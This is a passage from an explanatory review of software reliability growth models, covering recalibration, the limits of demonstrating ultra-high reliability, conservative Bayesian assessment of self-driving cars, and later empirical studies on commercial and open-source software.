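Another way to improve on a single model is to combine several. In *Combinations of predictions obtained from different software reliability growth models*, Lu, Brocklehurst and Littlewood (1993) compared two ways to do this. "Switching" takes the next prediction from whichever system has had the highest prequential likelihood recently. The Bayesian alternative is the likelihood-weighted average described earlier, with weights based only on recent predictions.

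According to Brocklehurst, averaging was slightly more accurate than switching, but both did only about as well as the best system in the group. They clearly beat it only when every system in the group was grossly wrong, and even then recalibration gave a larger improvement.

Averaging has limited power because a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. If nine models give chances between 40% and 60% to something that really has an 80% chance, no choice of weights will produce 80%. Errors cancel only when some models are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so they cancel little on a record like SS3, where most of the models agree and are wrong. Recalibration can move a prediction outside the models' range. In the example with five failures, it changed A's 37% chance of running for 100 hours to 11% without using a second model.

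Lu and colleagues combined the predictions of eight raw models, then those of the eight recalibrated versions, then all 16. Including the less accurate group, which was usually the raw one, made the result slightly worse. It is therefore better to recalibrate first and combine only the recalibrated predictions. These are usually close together, and combining them adds little accuracy. The main benefit of combining them is that nobody has to study dozens of plots to pick a prediction system.

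In *Applying Reliability Models More Effectively* (1992), Michael Lyu and Allen Nikora also tested simpler schemes, which weighted all predictions equally or gave less weight to the most optimistic and pessimistic ones. None did better than weighting the systems by how well they had predicted the latest failure.

In her own trial, Brocklehurst switched among all the raw and recalibrated systems, basing the choice on the last 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 predictions. The resulting series had no significant bias on any of the seven records, whatever the window. Choosing by the latest prediction alone worked surprisingly well on some records but was clearly worse than a longer window on others, and its predicted medians tended to jump about.

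She advised running a small but varied group of models. Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto usually gave such similar predictions that using both added nothing, and there was little point in including either unless the analyst also used windows. A user without statistical training could start with the simple methods and the power law, whose parameters come from an explicit formula, then recalibrate them all and let a program choose among them. Recalibrating a single model would be riskier, since that model might be too noisy or have an error that keeps changing.

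### Longer forecasts

All of these corrections are for predictions of the next failure. A manager who wants to predict how the program will behave 50 failures from now can't simply apply them.

The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves compared earlier show why recalibrating on short-term errors may not correct long-term predictions. After 100 hours, the average time between failures is 4.9 hours on the Goel–Okumoto curve and 3.5 hours on the Musa–Okumoto curve. If the Musa–Okumoto curve is the true one, the other is too optimistic by a factor of 1.4, an error that recalibration could correct using recent predictions. But between 200 and 1,000 hours the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts fewer than 3 failures and the Musa–Okumoto curve nearly 60, a more than twentyfold difference that a user could not anticipate from the short-term errors.

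The shortcut's failure in the simulation had already shown that a u-plot of one kind of prediction may not correct another kind. To correct forecasts made 20 failures ahead, an analyst needs a u-plot of earlier forecasts made equally far ahead. Collecting fifty of these without overlap would take 1,000 failures. Overlapping forecasts are easier to collect, but they share most of their failures and so provide much less evidence than the same number of separate forecasts.

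Brocklehurst called this problem "possibly insurmountable" for a single failure record. Other programs' records might show whether systems that predict the next failure well also make good long forecasts, though she doubted it. She thought it even less likely that anyone could work out the correction for a long forecast from errors in short ones. The remaining option was to look for a model whose long forecasts had been accurate on many other programs.

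## Why a good trend cannot prove very high reliability, 1993 to 2020

By the early 1990s, analysts could often predict a program's next failure fairly accurately, and they could check the accuracy of their predictions. But the programs they studied failed often. System 1, for example, failed 136 times in less than 25 hours of execution. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that the same methods could not support claims about software that should almost never fail, and that better models would not help.

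The best-known requirement of this kind comes from civil aviation, which allows a critical system less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This limit is more reasonable than it looks, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

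A growth model has to be fitted to past failures. Abdel-Ghaly's prediction systems used 35 failures of System 1 before they predicted the next one. An airliner's control system should have no catastrophic failure in its whole service life, so any record with enough of them to fit a model would already show that the system was unacceptable. An analyst could count minor failures instead, but would then need to know what share of failures are catastrophic, and there would be almost no data on that either.

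The failure record also covers earlier versions of the program, while the safety claim is about the version produced by the last repair. Using a growth model to predict that version's reliability means assuming that the last repair was much like the earlier ones.

### The latest change

That assumption may be true of repairs on average but wrong about the latest one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that only the prediction made after the latest change matters for current safety. If that change has made the system much worse, the predictions will follow the old trend until the next failure, which will come surprisingly early.

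The risk matters more as a program gets better. Suppose that one repair in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours. For a program that already fails every 100 hours, this risk raises the expected failure rate after a repair by only 1%. For a program whose trend has reached one failure per million hours, it raises the expected rate about a hundredfold, to one failure per 9,900 hours. Yet there is about a 60% chance that a record of 50 repairs contains no bad ones, so the analyst may have no data from which to estimate the risk.

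Most growth models assume that repairs are perfect, or average the bad ones into the long-term trend. Littlewood and Verrall's model allows for harmful repairs, but it infers how much harm they are likely to do from the past. Recalibration also relies on the past, because it corrects a model's usual errors. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that confidence in a repair seems to come only from running the program for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by it. They also cite Adams's evidence that in some large systems the next repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

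### Diminishing returns

Even if every repair were perfect, growth would be too slow. Littlewood and Strigini compared the estimated mean time to the next failure of a command and control program with the test time it had taken to get there:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Test time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 seconds | 289 seconds | 22 |
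| 70 | 16,186 seconds | 438 seconds | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 seconds | 776 seconds | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 seconds | 1,054 seconds | 70 |

Test time rose almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, while the mean rose less than fourfold. If the pattern continued, every further tenfold improvement in the mean would take about 80 times as much testing. Faults of unequal size would produce this pattern.

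In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

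A growth model might shorten the wait, because it can predict a low failure rate before anyone has observed one. Butler and Finelli estimated by how much, using the six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment. They extended each program's log-linear trend indefinitely and assumed ten inputs per second. For one program, the line reached the required rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that fault alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

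The growth model therefore reduces the required testing by a factor of between 2 and 25, but the testers need a reduction by a factor of about a million. Even the smaller reduction depends on extrapolating a trend far beyond the few faults used to estimate it. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate for moderately reliable software to remain accurate for extremely reliable software, and no feasible experiment could show whether it does.

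They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can run each one quickly, because testers can fit many years of service into a short test. A system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs per second, would produce its first failure after an average of only 16 days of testing. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, using a growth model would still require 19 to 66 years of testing to find the last fault. Flight control software does not fit the exception because it typically handles ten or more inputs every second. Testers also have to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

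### What a failure-free run is worth

If the programmers stop changing the program and the testers run the final version, the problem of the latest change goes away. The best possible result is then no failures, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much that would prove.

Let the program have an unknown constant failure rate λ, and let an observer with no relevant knowledge treat all values of λ as equally plausible. The chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, once the observer has seen such a run, the density for λ is

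t e^(−λt),

where the t in front makes the total probability equal to 1. The chance of a further s hours without failure is e^(−λs), averaged over this density:

∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

**After t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is only one half.** After 1,000 hours, the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to see a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years.

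A flat prior assumes that the observer starts from complete ignorance, but the engineers may have used good methods and built similar systems before. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this prior is unrealistic, so they ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours once it has survived 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must give it a 46% chance before the test begins, and the 1,000 hours of testing raise this only to 50%.

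A good development method could justify such a belief, but only with a very long track record. If an observer knows only that all n products built with a method have met their reliability targets, a similar calculation gives the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own target. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target, even if it is comparable to the old ones.

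Some engineers have responded by lowering the reliability they require of the software. The original requirement for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. About 3,000 representative test demands without a failure would support that figure at the 95% confidence level. The Sizewell designers had also provided a simpler, hard-wired backup that could handle most demands. In civil aviation, certification relied on good development practice. The guidelines of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because their writers did not trust any available method of estimating them.

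### Space Shuttle flight software

Norman Schneidewind of the US Naval Postgraduate School took a more favourable view of growth models. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (1997), he applied his own model to the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle. In this model, the failure rate declines exponentially, as in the Goel–Okumoto model, but the analyst may discard early data that no longer represent the program.

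He proposed two conditions for launch. The expected number of remaining failures should be less than one, and the predicted time to the next failure should be longer than the mission. One version of the software had failed seven times in 18 periods, each consisting of 30 days of continuous execution. The model predicted 4.76 more failures, with the next after 3.87 periods, or about 116 days. For an eight-day mission, the software easily met the second condition but not the first. The model predicted that 34 more periods of testing would reduce the expected number of remaining failures to 0.60, which would meet the first condition.

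Schneidewind checked his method against the later history of the software. These are some of the results for three other versions:

| Version and prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| B, failures remaining after 20 periods | 0.95 | 1 |
| C, failures remaining after 20 periods | 1.87 | 2 |
| D, failures remaining after 18 periods | 7.36 | 4 |
| C, periods until the next failure | 4.2 | 7.6 |
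| D, periods until the next failure | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Version B's last recorded failure came after more than 43 periods without one, so the prediction that about one failure remained was impressive. The average error over 18 such comparisons was 23%. However, the 18 include both predictions of the time to the next failure twice, in slightly different forms, and several others are closely related. The "actual" number of remaining failures is also partly an assumption, because Schneidewind treated a version as having none left if it had run for years without another reported failure.

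These forecasts are respectable given that the four versions had only 7 to 14 failures each, but they are for failures in general. None of the failures belonged to the most severe class, which covers serious danger to the crew or vehicle, so the model had no data on how often such failures occur. Schneidewind regarded counting all failures as the more cautious choice, which is fair if the aim is to have no failures of any kind.

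The two launch conditions are also weaker than they sound. When the first version's next failure was supposedly 116 days away, the fitted model implied about a 7% chance of a failure during an eight-day mission. After the additional testing needed to meet the condition on remaining failures, the chance would still have been about 1%, or roughly one failure per 20,000 hours. Most such failures would presumably be minor, but the growth model can't estimate how many.

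The absence of severe failures is better evidence about safety, but it has the same limits as any failure-free run. The four versions ran for about 138,000 hours in total. Even if they had been a single unchanged program, the flat-prior formula would give about a 1 in 720 chance of a severe failure on the next eight-day mission. Schneidewind recommended his method for deciding how long to test, alongside inspections, reviews and the judgement of experienced staff, and the Shuttle results support using it this way. He did not claim that it could guarantee safety.

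### A bound from the number of faults

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London consultancy Adelard, looked for a long-term prediction that would be safe to rely on even if it was far from the best estimate. In *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (1996), they derived an upper limit on the expected failure rate that does not depend on how large the faults are.

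As in Miller's class of models, the expected contribution of a fault with rate λ to the failure rate after t hours is

λe^(−λt).

If λ is large, the fault has almost certainly shown itself by then and gone. If λ is small, the fault may still be there but hardly matters. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

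N / (et).

For 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. The limit applies to the average over many such programs, so an individual program can be somewhat worse. If all 100 faults had exactly the worst rate, about 37 of them would typically remain.

The limit is cautious because faults can't stay at the worst rate, which itself changes as t increases. The table compares it with the earlier example of Littlewood's model, which has 100 unequal faults that each cause one failure per 100 hours on average:

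| Hours of use | Hours per failure, Littlewood's model | Hours per failure, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 121 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 272 |

The calculation assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, that every failure leads at once to a correct repair, that a repair doesn't affect the other faults, and that the program's failure rate is the sum of the faults' separate rates. If a fault typically causes three failures before programmers fix it, the limit is three times as high. The analyst also needs a value for N, and the failure record is a poor source for it, as the trouble with the Jelinski–Moranda model showed. An estimate of N that is ten times too low makes the limit ten times too low.

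A fault introduced by the latest repair is not among the original N and has survived no testing, but the same reasoning applies to it if time is counted from the repair. If there is a 1% chance that the repair introduced a fault, that fault's expected contribution falls below one failure per million hours after about 3,700 hours of further use, whatever its size. Bringing even a single fault below one failure per billion hours takes up to 370 million hours, or 42,000 years, so the bound doesn't make very high reliability any easier to demonstrate.

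A later extension, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002), calculated the chance that a program survives a second period as long as the first. For a program that began with one fault, the chance is at least 75%. In the worst case, the fault has an even chance of appearing in the first period, after which it is removed. If it doesn't appear then, it has an even chance of staying hidden through the second period. For a program that began with five faults, the minimum falls to 24%.

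The figures improve greatly if the program may have no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure that it has none, and certain that it has at most one, the chance of surviving the second period is at least 97.5%, and the chance of never failing is at least 90%. Littlewood says he might accept a logical argument that a very simple program has no faults, but not a claim that it fails once in a billion hours, because that would mean accepting that the program may have faults but that they hardly ever cause failures.

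Bishop has also argued that a safety claim need not depend on the software alone. Something outside the software may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can correct a fault after it first causes a failure in service, which limits the number of accidents it can cause.

### The least favourable prior

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior distribution, and few assessors could honestly supply one. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure" but have no opinion on how the probability is spread above and below that figure. Choosing a convenient curve to complete the distribution adds beliefs that nobody holds, and when testing produces few or no failures, those beliefs can determine the result.

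Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that agree with the stated belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied a simple case of an expert with limited beliefs. Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to records that include some failures, using self-driving cars as their example.

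American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A car with the human fatality rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was at least 100 times safer than human drivers.

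The least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and 10% on a car only just worse than them. A much more dangerous car would be easier to rule out, because it would probably have killed someone already. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Over 69 million miles, the safer car has a 99% chance of causing no fatality and the other car a 47% chance. A record with no fatalities is 2.1 times as likely with the safer car, which raises the odds to 19 to 1.

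The test needs 206 million fewer miles because it only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. If the assessor starts out only 10% sure that the car is 100 times safer, the requirement becomes 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong initial confidence might come from a simple subsystem, separate from the machine learning, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Without something like this, 90% confidence in such a safe car before any road testing would be hard to defend.

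With this method, the assessor can never claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, however many miles it drives without a fatality, because the stated belief does not cover fatality rates below that level. When there are fatalities, the method also requires many more miles than RAND's method does. To show with 95% confidence that a car is 20% safer than human drivers despite 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for RAND's.

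For less demanding uses, such as farm or factory vehicles, the required distances are practical. An assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is below one per 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to be 95% sure that it is below one per 1,000 miles.

Zhao and colleagues showed that the worst-case prior for estimating the average failure rate can be too optimistic about whether the rate is below a limit, and vice versa. An assessor therefore has to find the worst case separately for each question. The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) later showed how to include doubts about that assumption when assessing a system that has not failed.

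The latest-change problem remains, but an assessor can use conservative inference to calculate how much more driving a change requires. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the company then installs new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, all the old miles count and the car needs no more. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80%, it needs another 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. For the new version, the assessor no longer has the direct 90% belief in the design, only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

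Growth models could supply prior beliefs for conservative inference. Zhao and colleagues consider them useful for planning road tests, including forecasting how often human drivers will have to take over, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. For use as a source of priors, a model would have to be well calibrated for statements such as "the failure rate is below this limit with 99% probability". Analysts have rarely checked growth models at such high levels of confidence. The check needs a long record of predictions, because in 100 of them a model whose 99% statements were accurate would be wrong about once, and one whose statements were only 97% reliable would be wrong about three times.

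## How the models have done on later software, 1996 to 2026

Most commercial software can fail occasionally without endangering anyone, so its makers need less from a growth model than a safety assessor does. They mainly want to know how many faults customers will find after release and whether more testing is worth the cost. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have tried growth models on commercial products and on open-source software, whose bug reports are public.

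### Four releases at Tandem

Tandem Computers sold systems to businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, described four years of trials on parts of four Tandem software releases. Wood fitted models to the serious faults that testers found in the last stage before shipping and estimated how many remained. The table compares his estimates with the number of faults that came to light in the first year of use:

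| Release | Estimated faults remaining | Faults found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 and 3 together | 33 | 28 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Wood predicted the number of faults because he couldn't convert hours of testing into hours of customer use. This number helps a company decide how many people it needs to fix faults after release, but it doesn't show how often the software will fail.

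Wood warned that no single method had produced these predictions, which look excellent. He had to change the data or the model for each release, so their accuracy depended partly on his judgement. The estimates also took time to settle. After seven weeks of testing release 3, he estimated 5,000 total faults when he measured testing in hours, and 400 when he measured it as a percentage of the planned hours. The right answer was about 100, and the choice of unit should have made no difference.

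Of the nine models he tried, the simple Goel–Okumoto curve gave the most stable and accurate results. The predictions were credible only when he measured testing by processor time, not by calendar time or the number of tests. One reason is that some suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while a single sophisticated test could take a day.

Wood also found that he could use raw problem reports in place of confirmed faults, although 30% to 40% of the reports were duplicates or misunderstandings. Developers needed about two weeks to check most reports, so using the raw reports gave managers more up-to-date estimates when deciding whether to ship.

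### Fifty records and eight models

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) ran the largest test of actual forecasts among these later studies, in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*. They assembled 50 records, 22 from system testing, 10 from customers' use of commercial products and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each record and forecast the rest.

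Several of the eight are S-shaped. In these models the cumulative number of failures rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. The logistic curve, for example, is

μ(t) = a / (1 + ke^(−bt)),

where a is the eventual total. The Gompertz curve has a similar shape but a different formula. The inflection S-shaped model is

μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt)),

which is the Goel–Okumoto curve if β is zero and becomes S-shaped if β is greater than 1. A slow start is plausible if testers are still learning how the product works. Wood gives another reason: faults in the operating system may keep testers from running an application properly until someone fixes them.

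Ullah and colleagues counted a model as successful on a record if it met two conditions. It had to fit the first two thirds well, with an R² of at least 0.9, and its forecast of the final number of failures had to be within 10% of the actual number. (R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, with 1 for a perfect fit.) These are the results for five of the models:

| | System testing (22 records) | Customer use (10) | Open source (18) |
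|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Musa–Okumoto did best on the commercial records but succeeded on only about half of them, and it failed on all but one of the open-source records. Ullah and colleagues counted successes on no more than 8 of the 18 records for either Gompertz or the inflection model, yet they describe both as good predictors for all the open-source data.

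A good fit was a poor guide to forecast accuracy. The Musa–Okumoto model, fitted to the complete records, had an R² above 0.9 on all 50 but met both conditions on only 18. On the system-test records, several other models tended to forecast too few failures, much as the Jelinski–Moranda model had on System 1.

Even the 10% condition is less strict than it seems, because the final number includes failures that had already happened when the model made its forecast. Suppose a record ends with 100 failures, 85 of them in the first two thirds. Any forecast total from 90 to 110 counts as a success, so the model may predict from 5 to 25 further failures when the true number is 15. If 92 had already happened, a forecast of no further failures would count as a success.

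The 50 records are also not all independent. Four are Tandem releases, three are releases of one medical records system, and the US Navy's tactical data system, which Jelinski and Moranda modelled in 1972, seems to appear twice under slightly different names.

*Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* (Rana, Staron, Berger and colleagues, 2014) used data from large projects at Ericsson, Volvo Cars and Saab. It found the logistic and Gompertz models the most accurate, although both had done poorly on Ullah's system-test records.

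Rana and colleagues had more success with information from outside the current record. Using growth rates from a company's earlier projects improved their forecasts, and classifying a project by the expected shape of its curve helped them choose a model. Early in testing, a record contains little evidence about how the curve will level off, and a similar finished project can supply some. This result gives some support to Brocklehurst's suggestion of looking at other programs' records to judge long forecasts.

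Rana and colleagues also distinguish between two uses of a forecast. Managers need to know how many faults will arrive and when so that they can assign testers and programmers. They also need an accurate estimate of the eventual total, which is harder to predict, to decide whether to release the product.

### Eighty-eight open-source projects

Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, collected far more data. They used a program to download about 384,000 bug reports from 88 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and fitted nine models to each project. The average R² values were:

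| Model | Average R² | Adjustable constants |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0.979 | 3 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | 0.977 | 3 |
| Weibull | 0.976 | 3 |
| Hossain–Dahiya | 0.973 | 3 |
| Duane | 0.963 | 2 |
| Yamada exponential | 0.937 | 3 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.935 | 2 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.931 | 2 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 0.896 | 2 |

They concluded that growth models apply well to open-source software, although no single model suits every project. The models' ranking changed with the kind of software and the size of the project. When they divided the projects into three groups by number of faults, Hossain–Dahiya ranked first in the group with the fewest faults, log-logistic in the middle group and Weibull in the group with the most. Musa–Okumoto ranked near the bottom in all three.

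These R² values are weaker evidence than they look, because a cumulative count can only go up and almost any rising curve will follow it fairly closely. In the earlier Goel–Okumoto example, a program improves from one failure an hour to one every 4.9 hours. The best straight line through the curve of its cumulative failures has an R² of 0.96, which is higher than the averages of four of the nine models in the table, even though a straight line means that the program isn't improving at all. The ranking also reflects flexibility, since the four best-fitting models have three adjustable constants and the three worst have two.

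Mičko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test predictions and that a model can fit well but predict badly. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects, in which the Weibull model had the best fit of three models but the worst forecasts.

Another weakness of the bug reports is that they have dates but no measure of use. If a project's users double, its reports may double too, even though the software is no worse. This may explain why S-shaped curves often fit open-source records. Miller showed that the failure rate of a program with independent faults, steady use and perfect fixes can only fall. An S-shaped curve begins with a rising failure rate, so at least one of those conditions must be false. Slow adoption of a new release could produce the curve even if the release kept improving from the first day. Ullah and colleagues similarly suggest that users may be slow to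 react to a new release.

### Scores that later studies left out

Ullah and colleagues cite the papers on u-plots, prequential likelihood and recalibration but use none of these methods. Mičko and colleagues list seven earlier comparisons on open-source software, all of which relied on R², average squared error or a related measure of fit.

Nothing technical prevented these studies from using the scores, since Abdel-Ghaly had already applied them to records of failure counts. The scores would have answered questions that the studies leave open. A manager who hears that a model predicts 15 more failures also needs to know how likely 30 would be. Neither R² nor the error in a single forecast of the final total can show whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Ullah and colleagues also didn't try to correct the tendency to forecast too few failures, a consistent error of the sort that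 recalibration can often reduce.

The same scores would work for neural networks, which some researchers use in place of a growth formula. A neural network learns the shape of the curve from examples. It can have hundreds of adjustable constants, so a close fit to one short record is even weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than it is for a formula with three. To test a network fairly, an analyst has to train it without the later failures and then compare its forecasts of them with those of a simple model. If the network produces only an expected count, the analyst also has to attach probabilities to that count before drawing a u-plot.

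### When testing differs from use

Testers often deliberately break the assumption that future use will resemble the recorded use. They concentrate on difficult cases to find faults quickly, whereas customers mostly repeat ordinary tasks. Wood adds that customers' equipment and applications were too varied to imitate, and some of their systems were too large to reproduce in a laboratory.

Another problem is that once programmers have fixed every fault that a set of tests can reveal, the software will pass those tests each time they are repeated, however many other faults remain. An annex to IEEE (2008), an earlier edition of a guide from the engineering association IEEE, repeats the saying that "software learns to pass its tests". Customers benefit only if the tests resemble how they use the software. The annex also attributes most failures in use to mistakes in the requirements, which tests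 based on those requirements can't detect.

In *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* (2001), Daniel Jeske and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed adding a calibration factor to a standard growth model to correct for the difference between testing and use. A company can estimate the factor from an earlier release for which it has both test and field data. If the test data for that release implied one failure every 50 hours, but customers experienced one every 500, the factor is 10. If tests of the new release imply one failure every 80 hours, the company should then expect customers to see one every 800. For a new product, the company can use the factor from a similar product.

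Like recalibration, this corrects a new estimate by the size of an old error. It also assumes that the error will stay the same, which is doubtful if the new release has different faults. When Nagel and Skrivan changed the inputs to their programs, one fault caused failures about a sixth as often and another stopped causing them, so no single factor describes both changes. An average factor may still work for a large product with many faults, if testers and customers behave much as they did before.

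The Bell Labs model also allows for delays in fixing faults, during which the same fault may cause several failures. Because some faults stay in place until the next release, the model divides the failure rate into a part that falls as programmers fix faults and a part that stays constant. If the postponed faults together cause one failure every 1,000 hours, the release will fail at least that often, however long testing continues. An ordinary Goel–Okumoto curve would show the failure rate falling to zero.

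### When the software keeps growing

Jelinski and Moranda assumed a finished program that changes only when someone fixes a fault. Many companies now add features every few weeks and test old and new code together, so programmers introduce new faults while they remove old ones.

Wood faced this problem with releases 2 and 3, when Tandem added a substantial amount of code during testing. He fitted one curve to the failures before the addition and another to those after it. He then estimated when each failure would have occurred if all the code had been present from the start, and fitted a single model to the adjusted times. This approach is manageable for one large addition but becomes awkward when developers add a new feature every fortnight.

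van Driel, Bikker and colleagues (2020), in *Software Reliability for Agile Testing*, give each feature its own Jelinski–Moranda model, which starts when programmers finish the feature. If feature f is finished at time s and has a faults, each found at rate b, the expected number found by time t is

a(1 − e^(−b(t − s))).

Adding up these curves for all the features gives the expected total. The method requires each fault to be labeled with its feature.

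An invented example shows why the age of each feature matters. A team adds one feature at the start of each two-week sprint. Each feature brings 20 faults, and testers find 30% of the remaining faults in each sprint. They find 6 in the first sprint, about 10 in the second and 13 in the third, and the number keeps rising towards 20. A single growth model would show the software getting worse, although every feature is improving at the same steady rate.

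A new feature may have only two or three recorded faults. In the model, therefore, the values of a and b for different features come from common distributions, so that data from old features help to estimate the values for new ones. This Bayesian approach also avoids the infinite estimates that the original Jelinski–Moranda model can produce. The lighting company Signify, where van Driel works, had earlier tried the Goel–Okumoto model on its software, but in most cases the calculation did not converge.

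van Driel and colleagues applied the new model to 1,793 bug reports from 15 branches of the Mozilla project, which develops the Firefox browser, and to 270 faults from a connected lighting system. For the lighting system, they predicted only 1.5 more faults over the next ten sprints. But this assumes that the team adds no more features. In the invented example, testers would find about 38 more faults in the ten sprints after the fifth if development stopped, and about 192 if it continued at the same pace. The forecast that assumes no new features is useful for a team about to finish a product, but less so for one that never stops.

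The model also does not account for faults caused by two features interacting, and it assumes that testers give old features the same attention after new ones arrive. Nobody compared its forecasts with later failures in either case.

*Prediction of software reliability*, a second paper by van Driel, Bikker and Tijink (2021), used the model on eight lighting projects with about 10,000 reports. The forecasts of serious faults over the next ten sprints ranged from about 1 to 19 per project, but again the paper does not check them against what happened. It reports that faults seen in use fell by 40% after the company introduced the tool and its quality measures. Without similar projects for comparison, it is hard to know how much of that fall came from the forecasts and how much from closer attention to quality.

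### Are the models good enough?

The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of a US panel's report on the reliability of military systems, concludes that the models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Its main reason is that fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability does not improve steadily. It adds that the same software can be more reliable in some conditions of use than in others. Many developers also keep working until their software passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to model.

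The last point is hard to answer. The first applies to most growth models, but not to Littlewood and Verrall's, which allows for bad fixes. The panel also did not discuss scoring models on their past predictions or recalibrating them, both of which can help when a model's assumptions are wrong.

The National Research Council panel preferred predictions based on measurements of the code and its developers, such as how much of the code has recently changed, how complex it is and how the developers are organised. At Microsoft, researchers found that measures of organisational structure were the best predictors of failures in Windows. Testers can use such models to identify the parts of a program most likely to contain faults, even before anyone has run it. The models don't directly estimate how often the whole program will fail, so they can't fully replace a growth model. The panel was also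 careful not to assume that results from one organisation would apply to another.

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, reviewed the research and public data in 2024 and 2025. He found too little reliability data to show that any model consistently predicts better than the others. Nearly all the data used for the models came from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, when organisations paid to collect it. He criticised researchers for continuing to publish slight variations on old models, fitted to a few tiny datasets. By 2025 he was more confident that nobody had a model that could improve on worst-case estimates of the chance of encountering a fault in an hour of operation. He thought the problem might have no solution.

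The GitHub study shows that recent data are plentiful, but Jones's complaint still applies because those data don't record how much the software was used. An analyst can learn more about changes in reliability from the 136 processor times in Musa's System 1 than from thousands of bug reports that give only dates. Jones's conclusion seems too sweeping for short forecasts, since recalibrated models often predicted the next failure well in Brocklehurst's trials. It is more convincing for forecasts about new programs or customers whose use nobody has measured.

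He does see some hope that software researchers could use methods statisticians may already have for a similar problem in the oil industry. Oil companies estimate how many fields they have yet to find, and large fields tend to turn up before small ones, just as large faults do.

IEEE still recommends growth models, within limits. The current edition of its guide, IEEE 1633, came out in January 2017 and includes them among the methods for deciding when to stop testing or release a product (IEEE, 2017). It groups the models by whether the rate of finding faults is rising, falling or near its peak, and adds advice on software developed in stages. The guide does not cover safety. IEEE authorised a revision in November 2022 and still listed the revision as active in June 2026.

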